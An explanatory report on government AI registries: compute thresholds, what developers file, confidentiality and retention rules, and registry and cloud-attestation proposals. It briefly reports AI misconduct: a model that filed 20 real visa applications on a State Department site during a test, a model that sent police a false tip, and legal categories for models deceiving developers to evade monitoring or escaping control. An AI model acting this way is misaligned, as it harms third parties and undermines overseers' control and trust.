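# Who may see AI compute and safety filings held by governments, for what purposes, and for how long

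## What these registries hold and what the rules must decide

An AI registry is a collection of filings that a government requires AI developers to make about their companies, models or computing facilities. Governments have only recently begun to build them. California's law on the most powerful models has applied since January 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, for a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits and takes effect at about the same time. The European Union requires model documentation under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The United States has no federal equivalent. CNA reported in September 2026 that no federal reporting system generally requires companies to disclose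 dangerous behavior they find in their models.

Most of the reports that developers send to officials under these laws are not made public. A second set of rules governs what officials may do with them, which matters because the filings are valuable to many people besides the agency that asked for them.

### What developers file

The duty to file usually depends on compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. New York's definitions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, are typical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates,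 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. California uses the same compute threshold.

Registration is the simplest kind of filing. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer in New York to give its names, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. It does not require a compute figure, though the office that runs the registry may ask for more information. The office will publish the list of registrants, so anyone can infer that a listed company has used, or set out to use, more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in revenue.

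The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to document the number of operations used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the copy of the AI Act's annex at artificialintelligenceact.eu. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones), providers must also describe their evaluation strategies in detail and include the results, according to SpringLex's *Annex 11*. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help to someone building a weapon.

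Summaries of risk assessments concern models that outsiders may never have used. Under New York's law, a large frontier developer must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. California requires such summaries too, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. For models that reach customers, developers in California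 publish the results of such assessments at release, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, but the public has few other ways to learn what the confidential summaries cover.

Incident reports come last, and they are short. The form in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer has 72 hours to file. What qualifies is a "critical safety incident", and the law recognizes four kinds:

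- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

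This list is narrow. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an episode that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody died, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived its developer, so New York's definition probably would not cover the case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A registry with that definition would hold many more reports, most of them about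 events that caused no harm.

### What a compute figure gives away

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, the chips average 40% of that peak, and the run lasts 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations,

and the company has crossed the 10^26 threshold. This is a version of the hardware-based method, one of two that the European Commission's research centre presents in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The other method starts from the model's parameters.

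Whether the run crosses the line depends on the utilization rate, which outsiders cannot observe. At 25%, the same chips running for the same 90 days perform 0.97 × 10^26 operations, just under the line. At 40%, the run crosses the line on its 58th day. An official who wants to check a borderline case needs the company's logs to verify the rate.

Others might want to see these numbers too. The arithmetic uses round, illustrative figures of $30,000 for a chip and 1.4 kilowatts for its power draw, including its share of cooling and networking.

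A rival would care about the utilization rate and the schedule. If the rival averages 30% on similar chips, it learns that better engineering could get a third more computation out of hardware it already owns. The 90 days help it guess when the company's next model will be ready. Once the model is on sale, the rival can compare the model's quality with the compute used and judge how efficient the training recipe was.

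An export-control officer, who tries to keep advanced chips from legally barred buyers, would look at the count and the speed. The speed narrows down which product the company is using, and the officer can compare the count of 50,000 units with sales and license records. A mismatch might mean that chips came through an unrecorded reseller, or just that the company rents capacity from someone else.

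To an energy planner, the same run is a steady load of about 70 megawatts, or some 150 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. The planner would want to know where the load sits on the grid and whether the company will repeat the run. A tax official could compare the equipment's $1.5 billion value with the company's property declarations and depreciation deductions, and the location and dates of the run may affect which state can tax it. Neither the planner nor the tax official learns anything from this about whether the model is safe.

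Most of these inferences require the separate parts of the total. A total of 1.6 × 10^26 operations could come from 50,000 chips running for 90 days or 25,000 running for 180. But a reader can still learn a lot from the total, the training time and the energy used, which are close to the figures required by the European annex. If the training took 90 days, dividing the total by the time gives about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Dividing the energy by the time gives, in this example, 70 megawatts. The cluster is therefore doing about 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, which a careful reader could use to estimate the generation of chip even if the company never has to report its hardware.

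### Four questions about every filing

People often ask whether a filing is "confidential" as though that were one question. There are at least four:

1. Who may read it?
2. For what purposes may they use it?
3. How long do the company and the agency keep it?
4. Who checks that readers have kept to the rules?

A rule can settle who may see a filing without settling for what purposes or for how long. Need-to-know access limits a filing to staff whose task requires it, but it does not stop one of them from using the filing to open a tax inquiry. Without a purpose limit, a legal rule restricting use, nothing forbids that secondary use. The EU's documentation form has some of both limits. It marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model, and official requests must state their legal basis and purpose, according to the copy in IBF Solutions'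 *Model Documentation Form*.

Retention periods are especially confusing because they may be minimums or maximums. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice keep old versions of that form until ten years after the model goes on the market, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. New York developers must keep the unredacted originals of their published safety documents for five years, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both rules set a minimum for the company, but neither gives a date by which an agency must delete its own copy.

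The question lawmakers most easily forget is how to check that people follow the rules on using the filings. One answer is audited access, in which the system records each request and the reason for it, and someone later reviews the records.

A public-records exemption answers none of the four for readers inside government. Suppose a developer tells New York's office that a model has deceived its monitoring in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. A journalist requests the report, and the office lawfully refuses, because the reporting section exempts it. The same afternoon the office may send the report to another government body at its discretion, and the law directs it to consider sending reports to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The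 journalist has seen nothing. Within government the exemption puts no ceiling on the number of readers, does not restrict what the attorney general does with the report, and sets neither a deletion date nor a reviewer. (For reports on internal use, the section does require precautions so that only authorized staff have access. That is a separate rule, and the office may pass those summaries on too.)

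### The default protections in United States law

Where Congress has written no special rule for a filing, two general federal laws largely govern its disclosure. One is the Trade Secrets Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). Under it, a federal officer or employee commits a crime by disclosing, "to any extent not authorized by law", information from a filing that concerns a business's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or finances. A chip count or a utilization rate would very likely qualify. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender loses their job.

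The largest gap in the Act comes from the words "authorized by law". If a statute permits one agency to share filings with another, an official who does so commits no offense. The Act also punishes only disclosure, so an official can apply a safety filing to an unrelated matter within her own duties without violating it. It covers federal staff and a few people in similar positions, so it does not bind a state employee in Albany or Sacramento. It has no retention rule. Prosecutors enforce the Act but seldom bring cases. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions under the section for fiscal year 2026. That might mean that officials rarely leak or that investigators rarely catch them.

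The other law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, under which anyone may request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court set the current test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), where a newspaper had requested the amount each grocery store took in through the federal food-aid program. The majority dropped the lower courts' test, which was whether release would cause the business "substantial competitive harm". It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

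The words "at least" leave open whether private information loses its protection if the government never promised to keep it secret. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court declined to decide this because the government had made such a promise in that case. The question would arise for an AI filing submitted through a portal with no stated assurance of secrecy. The exemption also allows an agency to withhold information without requiring it to. The requester argued that a win for the grocers would only restore the government's discretion to withhold, and the justices relied on the government's pledge not to release the data unless a court made it. The Trade Secrets Act limits that discretion for business secrets. FOIA governs requests from outside the government, so it mostly doesn't cover the transfer of filings between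 federal offices. New York and California have their own public-records laws with their own exemptions.

### What each side wants from the rules

Agencies have a strong argument for detailed reports, fast reporting and the freedom to share what they receive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends passing incident reports to agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field, because developers and regulators see different parts of the problem. New York's office sits inside a department of financial services, where a report about a model that helped someone with a pathogen will do little good until a biologist reads it. Speed matters too. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, as Hoefer recounts, and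 the police heard in early October. Detail helps later, when reports accumulate and officials can see which failures recur and which safeguards caught them. A strict purpose limit could also block an unforeseen use that nearly everyone would approve of.

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies may report less if more people can see their filings. A useful incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company that expects such readers can comply with New York's form in two careful sentences, or conclude that the event does not quite meet the definition. Justice Gorsuch made a related point for the majority in 2019, writing that FOIA's balance can include assuring private parties about their proprietary information so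 that they cooperate and supply what the government needs. Leaks are another concern, because one breach of a registry could expose every frontier developer at once.

The evidence on how much less candid companies would be is indirect. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, and suggest that reporting works better where reporters share an interest in fixing the problem or where the law offers a safe harbor, a promise not to use a good-faith report to penalize the reporter. But many people handle vaccine reactions, while only a few companies train frontier models, and each has a regulator watching it and risks a large fine. The finding probably applies best to ambiguous events, where someone inside the company has to decide whether to file.

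The same authors doubt that the conflict is as sharp as either side makes it. They argue that AI companies' practices are immature, so the industry could disclose more with little risk to security or trade secrets. Companies can publish what competitors already know, and can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government can assure good information security. Much of the disagreement depends on whether it can, and a company with 50,000 chips to describe has reason to ask for that assurance before it files.

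Researchers and the public also complain that they cannot judge oversight they cannot see. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use, gave 14 major developers average scores of 47% for what they disclosed about risks and 31% for what they disclosed about measures against them. If incident reports are exempt from public records requests and nobody outside the agency can learn what it did with them, a journalist cannot find out whether officials ignored a warning. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part in the Argus Leader case, objected that a tool for probing the relationship between government and business should not be unavailable "whenever government and business wish ...". He would have required genuine economic harm before the exemption applied. The state laws offer a partial substitute by requiring agencies to publish a yearly account of incidents,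 anonymized and aggregated. California's is due starting in 2027 and New York's in 2028. With so few companies above the threshold, the agencies may struggle to make these accounts informative while keeping them anonymous.

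## Proposals for a national registry of AI models

The idea of an AI registry is a few years older than the state laws. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that countries set up registries for the largest models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They complained that only the AI companies knew what they were building and how they tested it, and that each company could only guess what the others were doing.

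Under one proposal, any developer whose model was at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to tell the government the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The company would keep the model itself and the data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for everyone, including customers, so buyers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

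Hadfield and colleagues suggested that, in the United States, a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could hold the filings. The essay understates the importance of this choice. Commerce also runs export controls, so its staff reading the filings would work in the same department as the officials who would most like to use them. Hadfield and colleagues saw this as a benefit, because they expected the registry to help civil servants enforce export limits, restrictions on biological weapons and "other existing laws". The filings would go only to governments, under duties of confidentiality that protected trade secrets "as appropriate", and the public would see the rest. The essay doesn't discuss who inside government could read the filings.

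New York's 2026 registry is broadly similar but collects much less, and it covers training data and capabilities only if the office requests that information.

### What a full registry would collect

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in detail. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is more a follow-up to their proposal than independent support for it.

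A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, are active while it runs;
- training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or has shown that it makes harm in that area easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

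The fields are as follows.

| Subject | What the developer reports | What it may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10% | How the total breaks down |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and kinds of data from a list | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, departures from standard designs | Exact configuration |
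| Hardware | Total capacity of its clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | Locations and detailed inventories |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code | |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests it has already run | Nothing, but no test is compulsory |
| After release | What it monitors, what triggers a response, and the response | The monitoring data |

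Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. Similar models could share one entry, and a new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the most capable model in that entry by some margin, such as 20%.

Some of these choices look worse now than in 2024. A model that a company uses only internally would never enter the registry. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, but argue that early filings would be less reliable and would cover many models that nobody ever deploys. But New York and California have since asked for summaries of the risks from internal use.

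The 10% tolerance could also cause runs near a legal threshold to be recorded on the wrong side of it. For example, the rules would allow a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations to be registered as 0.95 × 10^26, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

The hardware field can reveal a developer's chip utilization rate, which a rival would pay to know. The 50,000 chips in the earlier calculation have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 operations a second, so the reported total of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have taken about 37 days at full speed. Anyone who learns from another source that the run took 90 days can work out that the chips averaged about 40% of their peak. Leaving out the data-centre addresses protects the buildings from sabotage but does not hide the utilization rate.

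The proposal calls for a company's name, contacts and tax number, and lists further details that a registry "could" request, such as revenue from the model, foreign ownership, insurance and major clients. These details would help an official trace who is responsible after an accident, but they would be even more useful to a tax or competition office.

### The case for keeping it private

The main argument for the registry is that governments already register other dangerous things. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities, drug makers and medical devices. European law makes companies register any chemical they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organizations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins,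 with inspections and background checks.

These comparisons show that a registry is an ordinary tool, but they are less helpful on confidentiality because the examples' disclosure rules differ so much. The FDA publishes drug approvals and withholds clinical trial data, while only authorized staff and member states can see most of the nuclear accounts at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The pathogen programme also has inspectors who check what laboratories file, whereas the AI proposal includes no inspections.

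McKernon and colleagues recommend an almost entirely private registry, at least at first. Only "approved individuals within the government" would have access, and the public could use a portal only to check whether a given model is registered. McKernon and colleagues argue that malicious users could learn from test results which harmful tasks a model is good at, and that details of its design could speed up a race between companies. They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up, meet less resistance from the companies and "face less public scrutiny". Less scrutiny is an odd advantage to claim for an oversight body, particularly one whose officials nobody outside could check.

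They acknowledge past security failures, citing the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, and the break-in by a nun and two pacifists at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. They suggest that governments look to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. They also cite the US chemical-security programme as a precedent for storing sensitive filings safely, but intruders have since got into its files.

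The proposals mostly present sharing registry information as a benefit. Agencies would work from the same information and so take similar approaches, and governments could share information across borders in an emergency or recognize one another's registrations.

The proposal limits what information the registry collects but not how officials may use it. Under the proposal, the registry should require only the information its purposes need. Almost any use fits those purposes, which include enforcing export controls, writing new rules, licensing models, auditing laboratories and supporting laws on mandatory off-switches.

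The proposal also sets no retention period. One field records whether a model has left the market, which implies that entries outlast the products they describe, but there is no date by which an agency must delete them. The proposal does not require an access log either. If an approved official opened a company's entry to help a colleague with a tax case, no rule in the proposal would forbid it and no record would show it. A legislature could add limits on use, a retention period and an access log without changing the design, and in 2024 the paper was still making the case for having a registry at all.

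### Different readers, different files

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information according to who needs it. Only governments would receive details of development, such as compute, architecture and training data. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file reports of their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Hadfield is also an author of this paper, and several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

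A company might send evidence of a dangerous capability only to the relevant agencies, such as cyber findings to a cybersecurity agency and pathogen findings to a biosecurity agency. To qualify, an agency should show that it can secure the file, understand it and act on it impartially. Qualified agencies would see the company's name, while other companies would sometimes get an anonymized version.

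The appendices show how hard the sorting is, and the paper acknowledges that some items belong on both lists. A new technique for aligning a model (getting it to behave as intended), for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial secret. The government-only list for cybersecurity includes training hardware and the physical locations of data centres, which McKernon and colleagues would leave out of a registry. Results from testing whether a model can explain how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen would go to competitors and outside experts, with good reason, since they might fix the problem. But McKernon and colleagues count such results among the most hazardous to release.

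To keep filings accurate, Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors approved by regulators. They pair this with safe harbors from legal liability, because a duty to disclose test results might otherwise lead some developers to test less rigorously. They list misuse by "intended recipients" among the hazards and propose choosing recipients carefully, but they set no rule on what a recipient may do afterwards. The EU's documentation form goes further, since officials must state the purpose of a request.

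### Cloud companies as record keepers

A government could also limit what it holds by leaving records with companies that already have them. Most developers of large models rent chips from, or have close ties to, a few cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers keep usage records, check what customers tell regulators, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

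The government would see anonymized totals that show national trends, and would learn about a particular customer when a provider finds a violation or a regulator makes a lawful request. Providers might have to report routinely in some cases, such as very large training runs. The government would not see the customer's code, training data or model, since providers usually cannot inspect them and don't need to.

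The checks rely on what providers can observe from outside. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for the customer to fake. Power use and traffic between machines help show what kind of job is running, because a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers said that they often already collect such data to tune their services.

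The weak point in having compute providers report large jobs is identifying what each job is. Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 AI-chip workloads at MIT distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues warn that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. If a provider hosts 200 large jobs a year, four of which cross a reporting threshold, and its software wrongly flags 5% of the others, the regulator receives about ten false reports along with the four correct ones. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what each large job is for, and that staff investigate when the software's classification doesn't match the declaration.

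### Answering the question without handing over the file

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) approach the problem from computer science in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They use "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that enforce a rule about who learns what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

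Three obstacles make it hard to share information while preventing its misuse. Once someone has a copy, the sender can't control how it is used. Information also tends to come in bundles. A driver's license shown at a bar to prove age also reveals the holder's name and address, and the holder can't cut out the birth date because nobody would trust the scrap. Finally, an overseer appointed to prevent misuse knows more than anyone else, and someone has to watch the overseer.

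Their framework breaks a good arrangement into five parts. Input privacy means that the party doing a calculation can't see the figures that go into it. Output privacy means that the recipient can't work out those figures from the answer. Input verification shows that the figures came from a source the recipient trusts, and output verification shows that the calculation was done correctly. Flow governance settles who may change any of this. Cryptography can now provide much of what the framework requires, though in 2020 they thought the software was not yet ready for widespread use.

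### One threshold, three methods

The run in the earlier calculation used 50,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak, for a total of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. In this example, an agency wants to know only whether the total passed 10^26.

With a full filing, the company sends its chip count, chip speed, utilization, dates and logs, and the agency calculates the total compute. This gives the agency the best chance of catching a false figure, because it can check the numbers against one another and against the power bill. It also gives the agency the data that an export-control officer or a tax official could want, and that data stays in government systems after the calculation is done.

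With a provider's attestation, the cloud company answers yes or no to whether a customer's training run crossed the threshold, and the agency learns the customer, the provider and the answer. The provider must measure how busy the rented chips were, because its invoices show only that they could have performed up to 3.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed. The run crossed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 26% of peak. Some providers collect this usage data and others may not. The customer can also avoid a yes by splitting the work. If it trains for 45 days with one provider and then moves the half-trained model to another, each hosts 0.78 × 10^26 operations, and both truthfully answer no.

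The agency could close that gap by querying the providers' records without receiving them. Trask and colleagues don't discuss AI training, but their tools apply to it. Each provider digitally signs its own meter readings and keeps them. The providers then use secure multi-party computation to add the readings and compare the sum with 10^26 without seeing one another's figures. The agency receives a yes-or-no answer, but not the logs, along with a cryptographic proof that the calculation used the signed readings and that the arithmetic is right.

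Even yes-or-no answers about whether a training run's total compute has crossed a threshold leak information if the agency may ask as often as it likes. If the agency knows that the total lies between 10^25 and 10^27, it can find the total to within about 4% in seven questions by asking about a threshold in the middle of the range, then in the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Asking every day whether the run has crossed a threshold would reveal its schedule. So the law has to give somebody other than the agency control over which questions the agency may ask and how often.

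For a company that uses one provider, an attestation backed by utilization data seems sufficient and needs no new technology. The query is worth the extra effort when the work is spread over several providers, or when the agency would otherwise have to take a provider's word.

### Where limited views break down

The first worry is that nobody has checked the facts behind the answer. A cryptographic proof shows that the sum is right, but it doesn't show that the meters counted every chip or that the company assigned every job to the right run. New York counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold, so someone also has to decide which later jobs belong to the model. A company can enter false numbers in a full filing just as easily, but a reader can check those figures against one another, which isn't possible with a bare "yes". Random spot checks could partly make up for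 this, with an auditor reading a sample of the logs at the company's offices and taking no copies.

An agency that knows only that the run passed the threshold would struggle in an emergency. If thieves copied the model's weights on a Saturday, the agency wouldn't know which data centre to ask about, what the model can do or which other customers share the building. The usual reply is that the details still exist and the agency can get them. Heim and colleagues would have providers keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. Trask and colleagues mention legal escrow and deposit boxes that need several keys, and a developer, an agency and a judge could each hold one. That works if the law already says who uses the keys at a weekend and if the records still exist. A provider that deleted its utilization logs after 30 days would have lost the first two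 months of this run by the time it finished. An agency that keeps few details therefore depends on companies to keep them, and the law has to set how long.

The dependence on intermediaries is the objection I would expect to last, and it is partly unanswered.

Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI work happens at or with the big cloud companies, some of which develop frontier models themselves. A provider may be its customer's investor, partner or rival, and a provider that trains its own model would be vouching for itself. Their proposal covers such providers in principle, because its rules would also apply to a company's internal computing. They also want common reporting standards across providers, so that developers cannot avoid reporting by splitting a training run among them. They admit that a strict scheme in one country could push training to another.

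The provider already holds the usage data, so asking it to answer a question creates no new copy, and a few large providers are easier to supervise than all of their customers. These advantages do not apply to a company that trains on its own chips in its own buildings, where an outside auditor or the agency itself has to read the meters. If the agency reads them, officials are once again looking at the logs.

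## United States federal reporting: compute figures, then incidents

Federal officials asked AI developers for something close to a full filing two years before California's law took effect. On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. The survey carried out section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

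The order required reports from two groups. The first was developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The second group was anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster, who had to report its location and computing power.

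### From a survey to a quarterly duty

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a standing rule to follow the one-time survey, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A US person or company would have had to notify the Bureau if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations;
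- acquire, develop or come to hold a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits a second.

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, and the Bureau planned a separate survey for them.

The company with 50,000 chips in the earlier example would have had to report its training run but not its cluster, whose peak of 5 × 10^19 operations a second is half the cluster threshold. A cluster exactly at that threshold, averaging 40% of its peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. So the Bureau would have learned of nearly any site that could train a reportable model in a month or less. The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips often perform as a single step, counts as two operations. A company that counted it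 as one would put the run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 0.8 × 10^26, and would not report it.

Companies would have emailed their notices by the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. Because each notice covered plans for the next six months, a company planning to start a run on December 1 would have had to disclose it by July 15. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. The questions had to address the subjects in the executive order but could go beyond them. A company whose reportable activity had ended would still have had to confirm, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing to report.

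The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the filings. At the time, all or nearly all models in use fell below the model threshold.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds to decide who must report. The objection has some force, since the special threshold for biological models implies that a small model can be dangerous. But before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much compute the run will use and can't know what the model will be able to do. A rule that requires notice six months ahead therefore more or less has to use compute.

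The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. By then the Bureau had been collecting the same kind of information for more than seven months.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rule meant to carry out the order was still a proposal in the mid-November 2024 copy summarized in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It is unclear what happened to the survey answers, but they probably still exist, because agencies generally may not destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval. The 2024 proposal set no date for deleting them. An older statute sets the rules for reading them.

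### What section 705(d) protects

The Bureau collected the answers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau therefore presented its safety questions as questions about industry. It argued that military manufacturers were going to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, secure and hard to misuse. It also wanted to know whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds of model.

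It promised to treat all answers as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act. That clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information that the President deems confidential or for which the filer requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the President determines that "the withholding thereof is contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

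This clause gives filers strong protection. A filer can trigger it by asking, without showing that disclosure would cause harm. It forbids disclosure, whereas a FOIA exemption only permits an agency to withhold a document. The penalty also applies to "any person", while the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal staff.

The exception is broad, though, because the Act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security, space and help to foreign countries with critical infrastructure. The clause doesn't require the President to notify the company of a finding, give reasons or let the company contest it. It names only the President, but the President had delegated the Act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to the Bureau. An official could argue that the power to make the finding went with them.

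It is less clear whether another agency may read the file, because the clause does not define disclosure. The Code's notes on the section's history help a little. From 1953 to 1992, a second paragraph barred disclosure of information gathered by a price-control office "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A company could cite this as evidence that Congress regarded a transfer between agencies as a disclosure. The government could reply that Congress knew how to forbid such transfers and did so only in the paragraph it later repealed. The Bureau's practice fits the government's reading better, since the Bureau runs its industry surveys at the request of the Defense Department, Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies.

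A clearer disclosure clause elsewhere in Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets a Secretary share information with other domestic agencies, or with allied and partner governments, only as far as national security requires and subject to suitable confidentiality rules.

Even on the company's reading, section 705(d), like the Trade Secrets Act, limits disclosure but not use. A Bureau official who used the 2024 answers to open an export-control case would have disclosed nothing. Another part of the section requires regulations ensuring that the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry are defined before it begins and that no other agency already has adequate data. These regulations limit what the government may ask for, but not how it may later use the answers. The contents list of FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020) includes a provision in section 710 of the Act on employees' use of confidential information,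 which may limit what individual officials can do.

The clause has no retention limit. Another part of the Act sets an end date for Section 705. If the section lapsed, prosecutors could still pursue earlier leaks, but the text leaves unclear whether leaking an old filing after the lapse would be an offense.

### Testing under private rules

The Trump administration returned to frontier models in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Its main instruction on models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework through which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also set up a classified benchmarking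 process, with the National Security Agency (NSA) formally deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark is classified, companies can't calculate whether they have reached it, as they can with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. In late June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" for a time. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this a de facto licensing regime. He complained that it had no defined standards for when a model is safe to release, but thought it better than no action.

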